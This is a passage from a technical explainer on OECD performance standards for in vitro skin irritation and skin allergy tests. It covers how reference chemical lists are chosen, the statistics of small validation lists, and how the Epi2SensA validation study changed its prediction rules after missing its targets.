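However, neither general rule requires the substitute to give the same result in the reference method as the original chemical. Di-n-propyl disulphide is the only irritant on the TG 439 list that EPISKIN misses. If a developer replaced it with a similar sulphur compound that EPISKIN detects, EPISKIN's sensitivity on the list would rise from 90% to 100%, and the list would no longer reflect the method's accuracy. Reviewers should therefore check the whole list against the selection criteria after a substitution,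 not just the new chemical.

### Keeping the list out of development

The chemicals used to evaluate a test should be different from those used to design it. The official texts agree on this general principle, but their wording differs considerably.

| Text | What the developer should not do |
|---|---|
| ICCVAM guidelines, 2003 | Use the reference chemicals to develop the prediction model, or add extra chemicals that served to develop the test |
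| OECD Guidance Document 34, 2005 | Add extra chemicals that served to develop the test |
| Annex to TG 439, 2010 | Use the reference chemicals to develop new test methods |
| OECD web page on performance standards | Develop a similar method on a majority of the reference chemicals |

Paragraph 41 of Guidance Document 34 leaves out ICCVAM's sentence about the prediction model. Read literally, the paragraph allows a developer to tune a test on all 20 reference chemicals, but not to add a twenty-first that was used in developing the test. It is hard to see a reason for this, because the extra chemicals are optional, while the results on the 20 decide whether the test is similar enough.

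ICCVAM's sentence is also incomplete because it covers only the prediction model. A developer could still use the listed chemicals to choose the exposure time or the rinsing method, and either choice can change how the test classifies chemicals. TG 439 has the broadest wording because it covers all of development.

Suppose that every irritant on a list leaves fewer than 40% of the cells alive, while two harmless chemicals leave 46% and 48%. With a cutoff of 50%, both harmless chemicals are false positives. Lowering the cutoff to 45% corrects both errors. This may be a real improvement, or it may suit only those two chemicals and cause the test to miss irritants not on the list that leave 47% of the cells alive. The developer can find out only by testing other chemicals.

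The OECD advises developers to use a larger set of chemicals and preferably keep the reference chemicals for showing equivalence. Its warning against using "a majority" of the reference chemicals during development is weak, because ten out of 20 is not a majority. Suppose a developer adjusts a test until it correctly classifies five irritants and five non-irritants on the list, but it classifies only 60% of other chemicals correctly. It should then get about three of the five remaining irritants and three of the five remaining non-irritants right. Its sensitivity and specificity on the full list would both be 80%, enough to meet the minimum values in TG 439.

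A developer can fit a test to the list without being dishonest. Anyone designing a skin irritation test needs chemicals with good rabbit data, and the compilers of the list looked for the same thing, so the developer's chemicals are likely to overlap with those on the list. TG 439 adds to the overlap with a separate list of ten "proficiency chemicals", on which a laboratory must practise before it uses one of the accepted tests. All ten are among the 20 reference chemicals, so an experienced laboratory has probably handled half the list before it takes part in a study of a similar test. EPISKIN misclassifies none of the ten, which makes sense for checking a laboratory's skill but would make them a poor list for comparing tests.

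The list was not fully independent of the reference method either. Its compilers took the chemicals from EPISKIN's validation study and from earlier studies done while its developers were still optimising it. Before 2007, only one laboratory had tested heptanal with EPISKIN, and only during optimisation. This probably made little difference, because heptanal is a strong irritant that any useful test should detect. But a similar test must match figures that may rest partly on chemicals used to optimise EPISKIN.

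### What blind coding can prevent

Guidance Document 34 calls for a "sufficient number" of the reference chemicals to be tested under code, meaning that the technician doesn't know which chemical is in the vial. This prevents the technician from, for example, rinsing the tissue more thoroughly when the chemical is expected to be harmless.

Coding the vials also helps prevent bias in deciding which runs to keep. Under TG 439, each laboratory runs every reference chemical three times, with different batches of tissue, and may make up to two additional runs per chemical if some are invalid. A technician who knew the right answer might look harder for a technical fault in a run with the wrong result.

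Coding is less effective when the list is public. Only four of the 20 chemicals in TG 439 are solids, so a technician who knows the list can narrow a solid sample down to two irritants and two non-irritants. Technicians may recognize other chemicals by smell, particularly ones they have used before.

Blind coding can't prevent fitting that took place before the trial. If the developer chose the cutoff by looking at results for the listed chemicals, the test will do well on them even when the vials are coded.

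EpiDerm's skin irritation test shows how hard this problem can be to avoid. The original validation study, which ran from 2003 to 2006, included both EPISKIN and EpiDerm. EpiDerm was not sensitive enough to replace the rabbit test, so a follow-up study evaluated a modified protocol. ECVAM's reviewers then judged the modified test against the 2007 standard, but nearly all the chemicals in that standard came from the original study, so EpiDerm results for them already existed. This overlap doesn't show that anyone fitted the new protocol to the list, but coding the vials in the later trial could not rule that out.

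The EpiDerm team handled the problem better in their earlier corrosion study, where they tuned the test on a largely separate set of chemicals. Another possible remedy is to draw each study's chemicals from a larger, flexible pool.

### Why the skin irritation list changed

ECVAM's 2007 list followed the European Union's classification rules of the time. A chemical with a rabbit score of 2 or more carried the label R38, meaning "irritating to skin". In January 2009, the EU brought in new rules based on the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), the United Nations scheme for classifying chemicals. The threshold for an irritant, now called Category 2, rose to 2.3. The GHS also has an optional Category 3 for mild irritants, which the EU did not adopt.

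Three chemicals on the 2007 list had a score of exactly 2. Their correct classification changed, although the rabbit data and EPISKIN's results did not.

| Chemical | EPISKIN's verdict in 2007 | Under the old EU rules | Under the GHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexyl salicylate | Non-irritant | False negative | Correct |
| Terpinyl acetate | Non-irritant | False negative | Correct |
| Tri-isobutyl phosphate | Irritant | Correct | False positive |

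Keeping the old list would have left ECVAM with only seven irritants and 13 non-irritants. The revised list replaces six of the 20 chemicals, which restores the balance of ten and ten. The compilers removed terpinyl acetate and tri-isobutyl phosphate, along with two weaker and two stronger chemicals. Five of the six new chemicals are irritants under the GHS. The sixth, cinnamaldehyde, has a score of 2, so it now counts as a non-irritant, but EPISKIN misclassifies it as an irritant.

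The next table separates the effect of the new threshold from that of the new chemicals. The middle column shows EPISKIN's results on the old list under the GHS threshold.

| | 2007 list, old EU rules | 2007 list, GHS | 2010 list, GHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irritants and non-irritants | 10 and 10 | 7 and 13 | 10 and 10 |
| EPISKIN's sensitivity | 70% | 86% | 90% |
| EPISKIN's specificity | 80% | 77% | 70% |

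Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the new threshold, while most of the loss in specificity came from the choice of chemicals. The irritants on the new list are also stronger, with an average rabbit score of 3.0, up from 2.6. This was partly unavoidable, since the weakest irritants no longer counted as irritants. The minimum required sensitivity rose from 70% to 80%, and the minimum required specificity fell from 80% to 70%.

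The validators could reclassify the old results because they had planned for it. *The ECVAM International Validation Study on In Vitro Tests* (Eskes et al., 2007) explains how a committee chose the chemicals for the original study. The committee mainly looked for chemicals that were irritants or non-irritants under the EU rules and already had good animal data. A secondary objective was to analyse the results later under the GHS categories. Without that planning, the change of threshold might have required another laboratory study.

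The three chemicals on the revised list with scores of 1.7 or 2 can still be classified differently in different countries. TG 439 treats them as non-irritants, but countries that use Category 3 classify them as mild irritants. The test can't identify that category, so regulators in those countries may need further testing after a negative result.

### What the revision meant for accepted tests

Two similar tests had already passed under the old list. Cosmetics & Toiletries reported that ECVAM's scientific advisory committee endorsed the modified EpiDerm test and a test using another skin tissue, SkinEthic, in November 2008. The new EU rules took effect two months later.

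Neither test could keep its status automatically, because tests with identical scores under the old rules could have very different scores under the new ones. Suppose two tests each detected seven of the ten irritants on the 2007 list, just enough to pass. One missed the three chemicals with a score of 2, while the other missed three stronger irritants. Under the GHS, the chemicals with a score of 2 no longer counted as irritants, so the first test would have detected all seven that remained, a sensitivity of 100%. The second would have detected only four of the seven, or 57%.

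ECVAM did not make the developers start again, because the tissues, measurements and rabbit data were the same and only the cutoff between irritant and non-irritant had changed. In the background document to TG 439, the OECD (2010) describes how the tests had to be adapted to the new rules and re-evaluated, and reports SkinEthic's results on the 20 reference chemicals under both systems. ECVAM concluded in April 2009 that all three tests were suitable under the GHS, and the OECD included them in TG 439 the following year.

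Later developers had to use the revised standard. TG 439 also applies it to modifications of the three accepted tests, including EpiDerm and SkinEthic. The required values still come from EPISKIN, which limits how far performance can drift from one similar test to the next. CellSystems' epiCS and Sterlab's Skin+ have since passed the same way, according to peer reviews that the OECD published in 2019.

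Revising a list can involve legislators as well as toxicologists. The 20 chemicals were also written into EU law by *Commission Regulation (EC) No 761/2009* (2009). The OECD has since moved its skin irritation standard from TG 439 to a separate document, *Performance Standards for the Assessment of Proposed Similar or Modified In Vitro* methods. The move separates what laboratories need to run a test from what developers need to validate one. It should also make the list easier to revise without reopening the guideline.

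## Target values and what twenty chemicals can show

A similar test must then reach target values for accuracy and reproducibility on the reference chemicals. The OECD added EpiSensA, a skin allergy test, to its guidelines in 2024. As with EPISKIN, it took the target values for the EpiSensA standard from the reference method's own results.

Kao, a Japanese company, developed EpiSensA to test substances that don't dissolve well in water, which many other laboratory tests for skin allergy handle poorly. The technician puts the substance on reconstructed human epidermis for six hours, then measures the activity of four genes that skin cells switch on early in an allergic response. The result is positive if the activity of at least one gene exceeds its cutoff at a concentration that leaves 80% or more of the cells alive. The cutoff for the gene ATF3, for example, is 15 times its activity in tissue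 that received only the solvent.

### The targets as counts of chemicals

The OECD's *Draft Performance Standards for Assessment of Proposed Similar or Modified In Vitro* (2023) lists 14 sensitisers and 6 non-sensitisers, classified by their results in the mouse test (the LLNA). Eight of the sensitisers are strong (GHS Category 1A). At least three laboratories must test all 20 chemicals. Each tests 12 of them three times, to measure within-laboratory reproducibility, and the other eight once, which makes 44 samples per laboratory.

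The minimum values below are from this draft and match those that the OECD's *Peer Review Report of the Epi2sensA for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) quotes from the published standard.

| Measure | Minimum | Lowest passing count | EpiSensA's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 12 of 14 | 92.9% (13 of 14) |
| Specificity | 65% | 4 of 6 | 66.7% (4 of 6) |
| Accuracy | 85% | 17 of 20 | 85.0% (17 of 20) |
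| Within-laboratory reproducibility | 80% | 10 of 12 | 88.8% |
| Between-laboratory reproducibility | 80% | 16 of 20 | 94.1% |

The counts are more informative than the percentages because a score on so few chemicals can change only in large steps. Each of the six non-sensitisers changes specificity by 17 percentage points, so a minimum of 51% would be exactly as strict as 65%, since both require a test to classify at least four of the six correctly.

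### How the targets follow from EpiSensA's results

EpiSensA misclassifies three of the 20 chemicals. According to *Validation of the Epi2SensA Method Using the EpiDerm™ Model for Skin Sensitization* (Pellevoisin, Kojima and colleagues, 2026), it misses the sensitiser lauryl gallate and classifies two non-sensitisers, diethyl phthalate and 1-iodohexane, as positive. The OECD set the minimum accuracy and specificity at EpiSensA's own values, rounding the specificity down, and set the minimum sensitivity to allow one more missed sensitiser than EpiSensA has.

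The accuracy target limits how much that extra miss helps. A similar test that correctly identifies 12 sensitisers and 4 non-sensitisers meets both of those minimums but fails on accuracy, because it gets only 16 of 20 chemicals right. Together, the targets allow at most two missed sensitisers, two false positives and three errors in total. A similar test that repeats EpiSensA's three errors would therefore fail if it made one more.

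The OECD adds that a similar test shouldn't miss any strong sensitiser "unless a clear rationale can be given". EpiSensA itself needs this exception because it misses lauryl gallate, which is in Category 1A. The rationale is reasonable, since lauryl gallate probably has to oxidise or be metabolised before it can cause an allergy, and this takes time. According to the OECD's *Epidermal Sensitisation Assay (EpiSensA) Peer review Report* (2023), the developers got a positive result when they left the tissue for another 18 hours after the six-hour exposure.

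The reproducibility targets are more lenient. EpiSensA had to reach 85% reproducibility within laboratories in its validation study, while a similar test needs only 80%.

The targets come only from EpiSensA's results on this list. When Kao's laboratory tested 136 chemicals, EpiSensA had a sensitivity of 88.1%, a specificity of 65.7% and an accuracy of 82.4%, which is below the 85% minimum for accuracy. Results on the list are also slightly more reproducible. Laboratories agreed on 94.1% of the listed chemicals for which the OECD had data, compared with 88.9% of the chemicals in the validation study.

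The next table compares these targets with the skin irritation targets from the previous section. Its last two columns give the chance that a mediocre test would pass. The following section explains how to calculate that chance.

| Standard | Sensitivity: target and reference method's score | Specificity: target and reference method's score | Chance of passing on sensitivity if it is really 75% | Chance of passing on specificity if it is really 50% |
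|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin irritation, 2007 | 7 of 10; 7 of 10 | 8 of 10; 8 of 10 | 78% | 5% |
| Skin irritation, 2010 | 8 of 10; 9 of 10 | 7 of 10; 7 of 10 | 53% | 17% |
| Skin allergy (EpiSensA) | 12 of 14; 13 of 14 | 4 of 6; 4 of 6 | 28% | 34% |

The specificity target in all three standards equals the reference method's score. The two later standards allow one more missed hazard than the reference method has. The allergy standard is the strictest on missed hazards but the weakest on false alarms, mostly because it includes only six non-sensitisers. A test that classified harmless substances by tossing a coin would meet the allergy standard's specificity target about a third of the time.

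### How often a weaker test would pass

Suppose a test detects a proportion p of all sensitisers, and we try it on n sensitisers drawn at random. The chance that it detects exactly k of them is given by the binomial formula:

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chemicals from n. A test passes on sensitivity if it detects 12, 13 or 14 of the 14 sensitisers, so we add up those three chances. For a test with a true sensitivity of 75%, they are:

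- 12 detected: 91 × 0.75¹² × 0.25² = 0.180
- 13 detected: 14 × 0.75¹³ × 0.25 = 0.083
- 14 detected: 0.75¹⁴ = 0.018

The total is 0.281, so this test would pass about 28% of the time even though its true sensitivity is ten percentage points below the minimum. The same sum gives these results for other tests.

| True sensitivity | Chance of detecting at least 12 of 14 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4% |
| 70% | 16% |
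| 75% | 28% |
| 80% | 45% |
| 85% | 65% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 95% | 97% |

The list works well for rejecting very poor tests, but much less well for distinguishing a test that misses one sensitiser in four from one that misses one in ten. The better test would fail about 16% of the time.

A test must also meet the targets for specificity and accuracy, which lowers the chance of passing for both good and bad tests. A test with a true sensitivity of 75% and a true specificity of 65% would meet all three targets about 12% of the time. A test with a true sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 80% would meet them about 70% of the time. A test that matched EpiSensA's performance on the 136 chemicals would pass about 42% of the time, because its expected accuracy is below the minimum.

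However, these figures hold only if the chemicals are drawn at random each time, and developers all use the same published list. A faithful copy of EpiSensA should make the same three errors on that list and pass, unless it also misclassifies a chemical whose result is near a cutoff. The calculation is therefore a poor guide to how often good copies fail, but it is more useful for showing how little can be inferred from a pass about chemicals that aren't on the list.

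### What 12 of 14 says about other chemicals

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of true sensitivities that fit the observed result. For a small sample, the exact method is best, which calculates both limits from the binomial formula. The lower limit is the sensitivity at which a test would detect 12 or more of 14 chemicals only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is that at which it would detect 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

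If a test just passes by correctly identifying 12 of 14 sensitisers, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 57% to 98%, so it could detect nearly all sensitisers or miss about two in five. The interval for 4 of 6 non-sensitisers is wider, from 22% to 96%. EpiSensA classified 17 of the 20 chemicals correctly, which gives an interval from 62% to 97%, but it also has results for more than a hundred other chemicals, which narrow the estimate.

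Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because a test detects some sensitisers more reliably than others. The reviewers of EpiSensA reported that it classified about 6% of strong sensitisers and 15% of weaker ones as harmless. Those rates imply a sensitivity of about 90% for the list's eight strong and six weaker sensitisers, but 85% if a company submitted only weaker ones. The interval for 12 of 14 therefore applies only to a similar mix of strong and weaker sensitisers.

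### Three laboratories are not three lists

Three laboratories testing the same 14 sensitisers produce 42 results, but these still cover only 14 chemicals. If the test can't detect lauryl gallate, all three laboratories will probably miss it. Adding laboratories shows whether the protocol works in different laboratories, but provides almost no further information about chemicals that none of them tested.

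Averaging the laboratories' results can also hide a poor one. Suppose two laboratories detect all 14 sensitisers and the third detects eight. The average is 36 of 42, or 86%, which is above the minimum, but customers of the third laboratory would get a test with a measured sensitivity of 57%. The OECD's *Validation Report of the Epi2sensA for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) shows a milder case. Epi2SensA, a similar test on another tissue, had an average sensitivity of 88.1%, although one laboratory detected only 11 of 14 sensitisers.

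The draft standard is inconsistent about averages. It requires 80% reproducibility "within each participating laboratory", but its figure for EpiSensA is an average. For sensitivity and specificity, it explains how to derive each laboratory's verdicts but doesn't specify whether every laboratory must reach the minimum.

A good argument against requiring every laboratory to pass is that a sensitive test could fail by chance. A test with a true sensitivity of 90% has a 16% chance of failing in any one laboratory. If the laboratories' errors were independent, it would fail in at least one of three about 40% of the time. Laboratories tend to miss the same chemicals, so the real figure would be between 16% and 40%. A sensible compromise would be to apply the target to the average and set a lower minimum for each laboratory, such as 11 of 14.

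Results are also averaged within each laboratory. For the 12 chemicals that a laboratory tests three times, the most frequent result counts towards accuracy, whereas in normal use a single valid run usually decides the result. If a single run is right 70% of the time for some difficult chemical, the majority of three runs will be right 78% of the time, so the study slightly overstates how accurate the test will be for a customer. The reproducibility target partly compensates for this, because all three runs would agree only 37% of the time and the chemical would usually lower the test's reproducibility score.

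### Results close to a cutoff

Most of the inconsistency between runs comes from chemicals with results close to a cutoff. If a chemical makes ATF3 about 15 times as active as normal, small differences in the tissue or in pipetting will determine whether the result is positive.

Some chemicals on the list give results near the cutoffs. Benzisothiazolinone, a sensitiser, has fallen on both sides of the cutoff for all four genes. In EpiSensA's validation study, all three laboratories classified it as a non-sensitiser in at least one run, and one misclassified it overall. Cetrimide, a non-sensitiser, raises the activity of two genes almost to their cutoffs. If a similar test detects 11 of the other 13 sensitisers, whether it meets the sensitivity target depends only on its result for benzisothiazolinone.

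The usual remedy is a borderline range, in which the laboratory reports a result as neither positive nor negative. EpiSensA's developers tried a range of 10% on either side of each cutoff (13.5 to 16.5 for ATF3). Three sensitisers that the test had missed then became borderline. The developers also argued that EpiSensA had fewer borderline results than two accepted tests on cultured cells, KeratinoSens (5.9%) and h-CLAT (6.7%).

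The reviewers in 2022 treated borderline ranges as a matter for later, when regulators might want to combine EpiSensA with other tests under a fixed rule. By 2026, every method in TG 442D, the guideline that includes EpiSensA, had to have them, according to the peer review of Epi2SensA.

Calling a result borderline is more honest than forcing a verdict, but it makes the targets ambiguous. Suppose a test detects 11 of the 14 sensitisers, and two of its three misses are borderline. If the borderline results count as errors, the test's sensitivity is 79% and it fails. If the developer leaves them out, its sensitivity is 11 of 12, or 92%, and it passes. The OECD would need to decide how to count borderline results before a study begins, since a developer who has seen the results will naturally prefer to leave these misses out.

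### Reaching a minimum is not the same as being equivalent

The OECD advises developers to use the reference chemicals to determine "equivalence of performance", and under the standard, a test's values should be "comparable or better" than EpiSensA's. But a test can meet all the accuracy targets without being equivalent to EpiSensA in the ordinary sense.

A hypothetical test could correctly classify the three chemicals EpiSensA gets wrong, but miss abietic acid and give false positives for hexane and lactic acid. It would have the same sensitivity, specificity and accuracy as EpiSensA, but the two tests would disagree on six of the 20 chemicals. A company that switched tests could get a different result for 30% of its products if they resembled those 20 chemicals.

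To detect this, reviewers must compare the two tests chemical by chemical. They can do this because the standard lists EpiSensA's classification of every chemical and which genes exceeded their cutoffs, but none of the target values depends on the comparison. It would be useful to add a minimum rate of agreement with EpiSensA. The minimum shouldn't be too high, because a new test that corrects one of EpiSensA's errors would also agree with it less often.

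To meet the stricter standard of statistical equivalence, the developer would have to state the largest difference that regulators could tolerate, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Twenty chemicals are too few for this unless the tolerance is large. Even if two tests agreed on all 20, the data would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with disagreement on up to 14% of other chemicals. The tests would have to agree on 59 out of 59 chemicals to bring that limit below 5%.

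An equivalence test also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can't rule out an important difference with a small study. When the standard is a minimum score, a small study can help a weak test pass because luck plays a larger part. Regulators who want the assurance of an equivalence test can't get it just by raising the minimum on the same 20 chemicals. If they required 14 of 14, a test with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail 77% of the time, and EpiSensA itself would fail.

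### Why a short list may still be enough

The best defence of the short list is that it adds to other evidence. EpiSensA's reviewers recommended a "limited assessment" of similar tests instead of a formal validation, and pointed to the lists of 20 chemicals for other skin allergy tests. They relied partly on experience with the method, which Kao first developed on EpiDerm in 2013 and later moved to LabCyte EPI-MODEL24, the Japanese tissue used in the validation study. That experience already provided some evidence that the four genes respond to sensitisers in more than one tissue.

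Suppose, for simplicity, that every candidate test has a true sensitivity of either 90% or 75%. A test with 90% sensitivity is three times as likely to meet the sensitivity target as one with 75% (84% against 28%), so meeting the target triples the odds that a candidate has the higher sensitivity.

| Chance that the test is the better one, before the study | Chance after it meets the sensitivity target |
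|---|---|
| 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 96% |

A pass is fairly convincing for a close copy that regulators already had good reason to trust, but it would leave them unsure about a new kind of test with no history. This is why the essential components come first in a performance standard.

The chemicals on the list are also more informative than a random sample of the same size. The OECD selected them to cover strong and weak sensitisers, different chemical groups and different mechanisms, so reviewers are more likely to detect a copy that does not respond to one type of substance. Because the reference results are known, reviewers can also investigate each unexpected result instead of only counting it.

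A longer list would better distinguish more sensitive tests from less sensitive ones. With 56 sensitisers and the same 85% minimum, a test with a true sensitivity of 75% would pass only 4% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass 90% of the time. But a list four times as long would need 24 non-sensitisers as well, and all 80 chemicals would need reliable animal data. In the Epi2SensA study, a run of four samples used 60 to 66 pieces of tissue, so each full set of 44 samples needed about 700. The longer list would need about 2,800 pieces per laboratory, excluding failed runs and the preliminary tests to find suitable concentrations.

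Regulators could get much of the benefit more cheaply by having one laboratory test the additional chemicals once each, because the main shortage is of chemicals, not repeated runs. For EpiSensA, for example, three laboratories established reproducibility on 27 chemicals, while most of the evidence for accuracy came from the 136 that a single laboratory tested.

Starting from 90% confidence is also harder to defend the further a developer departs from the original method, for example by changing the tissue, the exposure and the prediction model together. If the starting confidence were 50%, there would still be a 25% chance that a test that met the sensitivity target misses a quarter of all sensitisers.

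## A similar-method study from failed targets to a pass

Epi2SensA is a version of EpiSensA that uses EpiDerm, a skin tissue made by the US company MatTek. Its developers also changed the exposure, and then changed the prediction model after the test missed three of its five targets in a blind study. The OECD added the revised test to its guidelines in 2026.

A second tissue was wanted because EpiSensA's own tissue, LabCyte EPI-MODEL24, is available mainly in Japan, and because a laboratory with two suppliers can keep working if one has production problems. EpiDerm was an obvious candidate because Kao had used it for the first version of EpiSensA. According to the OECD's validation report, Kao switched to LabCyte because it wanted a tissue made locally.

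### Adapting the protocol to EpiDerm

MatTek kept the four genes and their cutoffs. Pellevoisin, Kojima and colleagues (2026) explain in *Validation of the Epi2SensA Method Using the EpiDerm™ Model* that MatTek changed most of the steps before the measurement.

| Feature | EpiSensA | Epi2SensA | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 6 hours | 1 hour, then rinsing and 5 more hours | Six hours killed too many cells |
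| Volume applied | 5 microlitres | 10 microlitres | EpiDerm has about twice the surface area |
| Clotrimazole (a positive control) | 0.78% | 1.56% | The weaker dose failed in 40% of trial runs |
| Killed control | 10 microlitres of detergent on top of the tissue | 50 microlitres in the medium underneath | Detergent on top left many cells alive |

The test estimates viability from LDH, an enzyme that damaged cells leak. The technician compares the leak from treated tissue with the leak from a killed control, which is tissue killed on purpose. Suppose the treated tissue releases 30 units of LDH and completely dead tissue releases 100. Viability is then 70%. If the killed control is only partly dead and releases 60 units, viability appears to be only 50%. When EpiDerm's control was killed with EpiSensA's procedure, a different viability assay showed that 54% of its cells were still alive. The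 new procedure reduced this to 5%.

MatTek made all these changes before the blind study, but some of the chemicals it used to make them overlapped with those in the study. A MatTek poster (2024) lists two chemicals from the OECD's reference list, imidazolidinyl urea and benzyl butyl phthalate, among the substances used to optimise the protocol. MatTek had also already tried the test on all 20 reference chemicals.

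### Four laboratories and 44 coded samples

The study ran from June 2024 to August 2025. A core team of five managed it, including the statistician Sebastian Hoffmann and a representative of the Japanese validation centre. MatTek paid for the statistician and for VitroScreen, the Italian company that coded the chemicals.

MatTek was to train three laboratories that had never run the test: Eurofins in Munich, Burleson Research Technologies (BRT) in North Carolina, and the Food and Drug Safety Center (FDSC) in Japan. The FDSC had taken part in validating EpiSensA. The teams at Eurofins and BRT were new to the technique for measuring gene activity, and BRT had never worked with skin tissue.

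During the transfer phase, from July to December 2024, the laboratories practised on chemicals outside the reference list. All three newcomers misclassified salicylic acid, a non-sensitiser, as a sensitiser, and MatTek made the same mistake with glycerol. In one round with the sensitiser eugenol, all four laboratories failed the requirement that at least 80% of the cells survive. The managers discussed relaxing some acceptance criteria, but decided to keep the existing ones for the blind study and assess afterwards what effect changing them would have had.

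Then the FDSC reported that it didn't have time for the full set. It tested eight chemicals once each, and MatTek took its place as the third main laboratory. The study still had the three full data sets the performance standard requires, but one came from MatTek, which sells the tissue, had adapted the protocol and already knew how the test performed on the list.

Each main laboratory received 44 vials. VitroScreen used different codes for each laboratory and for each repeat of a chemical, so a technician couldn't match a vial to an earlier run. The laboratories had to find suitable concentrations for only ten of the vials. Each of the other 34 came with one of three preset concentration ranges, based on MatTek's earlier toxicity data. An OECD expert group had agreed to this because finding the range for every vial could have taken another 530 tissues per laboratory.

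Because of the shortcut, the study didn't fully test how laboratories choose concentrations, a step that a customer's laboratory must do itself and that can cause results to differ. The range also gave technicians a clue. All five vials in the most toxic group contained sensitisers (three of dinitrochlorobenzene and two of benzisothiazolinone), and a technician who knew the published list could have guessed this. The OECD's peer reviewers, however, thought the range gave technicians no expectation about gene activity. The clue probably made little difference, because an instrument measures gene activity.

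### The first analysis

The laboratories completed 40 runs, four of them invalid because a positive control had failed. Hoffmann classified the samples under EpiSensA's original rules before VitroScreen revealed the codes on 11 August 2025.

Average sensitivity was 90.5% and average specificity 66.7%, both above the minimum, but average accuracy was 83.3%, just short of the required 85%. Both measures of reproducibility were much further below their 80% minimum. Repeated runs within a laboratory agreed for only 63.9% of chemicals, and results from different laboratories agreed for 70%.

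Two non-sensitisers, cetrimide and diethyl phthalate, gave inconsistent results in all three main laboratories, often because of a single gene. At MatTek, for example, diethyl phthalate tested negative twice and positive once, when only DNAJB4 exceeded its cutoff.

### The two changes

The managers then had the data reanalysed with two new rules. A concentration counted if at least 60% of the cells survived, instead of 80%, and a substance was classed as a sensitiser only if at least two genes exceeded their cutoffs, instead of one.

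The second change reduces false positives and makes runs more consistent. Suppose that each of the four genes has a 10% chance of exceeding its cutoff by accident when the substance is harmless. If the genes vary independently, at least one will do so in 34% of runs, but two or more will do so in only 5%. However, the test now classifies a sensitiser that raises only one gene as a non-sensitiser.

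The table gives the number of correct or consistent results before and after the two changes.

| Measure | Minimum | MatTek | Eurofins | BRT | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-laboratory reproducibility (of 12) | 80% | 8 → 11 | 7 → 10 | 8 → 9 | 63.9% → 83.3% |
| Between-laboratory reproducibility (of 20) | 80% | | | | 70% → 85% |
| Sensitivity (of 14) | 85% | 13 → 13 | 12 → 11 | 13 → 13 | 90.5% → 88.1% |
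| Specificity (of 6) | 65% | 4 → 6 | 5 → 5 | 3 → 5 | 66.7% → 88.9% |
| Accuracy (of 20) | 85% | 17 → 19 | 17 → 16 | 16 → 18 | 83.3% → 88.3% |

Every average now met its target. Three single-laboratory values did not: sensitivity (78.6%) and accuracy (80%) at Eurofins, and within-laboratory reproducibility (75%) at BRT.

The test passed because of the two-gene rule; the new viability threshold alone would not have been enough. Hoffmann calculated the threshold's effect separately, and his figures imply an average within-laboratory reproducibility of 69% and a between-laboratory reproducibility of 75%. Average accuracy would have stayed at 83.3%, because a gain at MatTek would have offset a new false positive at Eurofins.

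This matters because the two changes have different histories. The managers were already considering looser acceptance criteria before VitroScreen shipped the coded vials. Accounts of the two-gene rule conflict. The peer reviewers write in one place that it followed from an interim analysis of the first two runs in each laboratory, and in another that the managers introduced it after the full analysis had failed. Pellevoisin and colleagues describe it as a response to seeing positive results that rested on one gene. If the managers had fixed the rule after the interim analysis, most of the data would have partly tested it, though still on the same 20 chemicals. But the published study plan contains no such commitment.

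The rule also has two versions. One requires the two genes to exceed their cutoffs at the same concentration, while the other allows each gene to do so at any concentration. The difference seems to have affected a result. Two genes exceeded their cutoffs in all three of BRT's runs with dinitrochlorobenzene, a strong sensitiser, yet one of those runs is classed as negative in the second analysis. The managers could not explain this, but the stricter version would if the two genes had responded at different concentrations in that run. Under the looser version, BRT would apparently have had ten consistent chemicals out of 12 and met the target.

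### How the managers explained the shortfalls

Eurofins missed lauryl gallate, dibutyl aniline and benzisothiazolinone. The managers pointed out that EpiSensA also misses lauryl gallate, that dibutyl aniline may not sensitise people, and that benzisothiazolinone had already caused trouble in EpiSensA's validation. They also blamed inexperience, since Eurofins tested benzisothiazolinone in its first two runs and left out the highest concentration in one of them.

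These are fair points, but the new two-gene rule contributed too. Under the original rules, Eurofins had classified benzisothiazolinone correctly in two of its three runs, one of them based on a single gene, GCLM. The lower viability threshold would have made the third run positive as well, again through GCLM alone. The two-gene rule made both single-gene results negative, which made the overall result negative. So the managers' statement that the 60% threshold made this chemical consistently positive across laboratories is true only under the old one-gene rule.

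Their arithmetic also overstates Eurofins's results. They state that "omitting" one of the three missed chemicals raises its sensitivity to 85.7% and its accuracy to 85%, but those figures (12 of 14 and 17 of 20) count the chemical as a correct result. Leaving it out would give 11 of 13 (84.6%) and 16 of 19 (84.2%), and both would still miss the target.

The managers attributed one inconsistent result at BRT to a mistake in diluting methyl heptine carbonate, a volatile sensitiser. The other eight runs with this chemical were clearly positive. In the inconsistent run, no gene responded at any concentration and almost all the cells survived, as if the substance had never reached the tissue. MatTek's preset range may have contributed, because it started at about 3% even though the laboratories' own range-finding showed they could test the chemical undiluted.

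The peer reviewers found this justification insufficient because it relied on an error being likely rather than documented. They asked what notebook entries or other documents the managers had checked. A dilution mistake is plausible but isn't a strong reason to disregard the result, because reproducibility is meant to include the mistakes that trained staff make with a protocol. A customer whose sensitiser tested negative because of such a mistake would still have a wrong result.

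### The biological reasons for the new rules

Pellevoisin and colleagues defend the 60% threshold because the LDH measurement tends to exaggerate cell death in EpiDerm. MatTek's correction of the killed control before the study weakened this reason somewhat, but they argue that some exaggeration may remain. They add that many stress responses appear only at concentrations that begin to harm cells. Their best evidence is that Kao used a 50% threshold when it first ran the test on EpiDerm and adopted 80% only after moving to LabCyte, so returning to a lower threshold with the original tissue is easy to justify.

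The case for two genes is weaker. The four genes reflect both inflammation and the cell's defences against stress, and Pellevoisin and colleagues argue that a response in two of them is less likely to be noise. This is partly right, but Nrf2 helps regulate both GCLM and DNAJB4, so a positive result in both may be one response measured twice. This pair produced BRT's only positive result in three runs with cetrimide. That result was a false positive, which the new rule wouldn't necessarily prevent.

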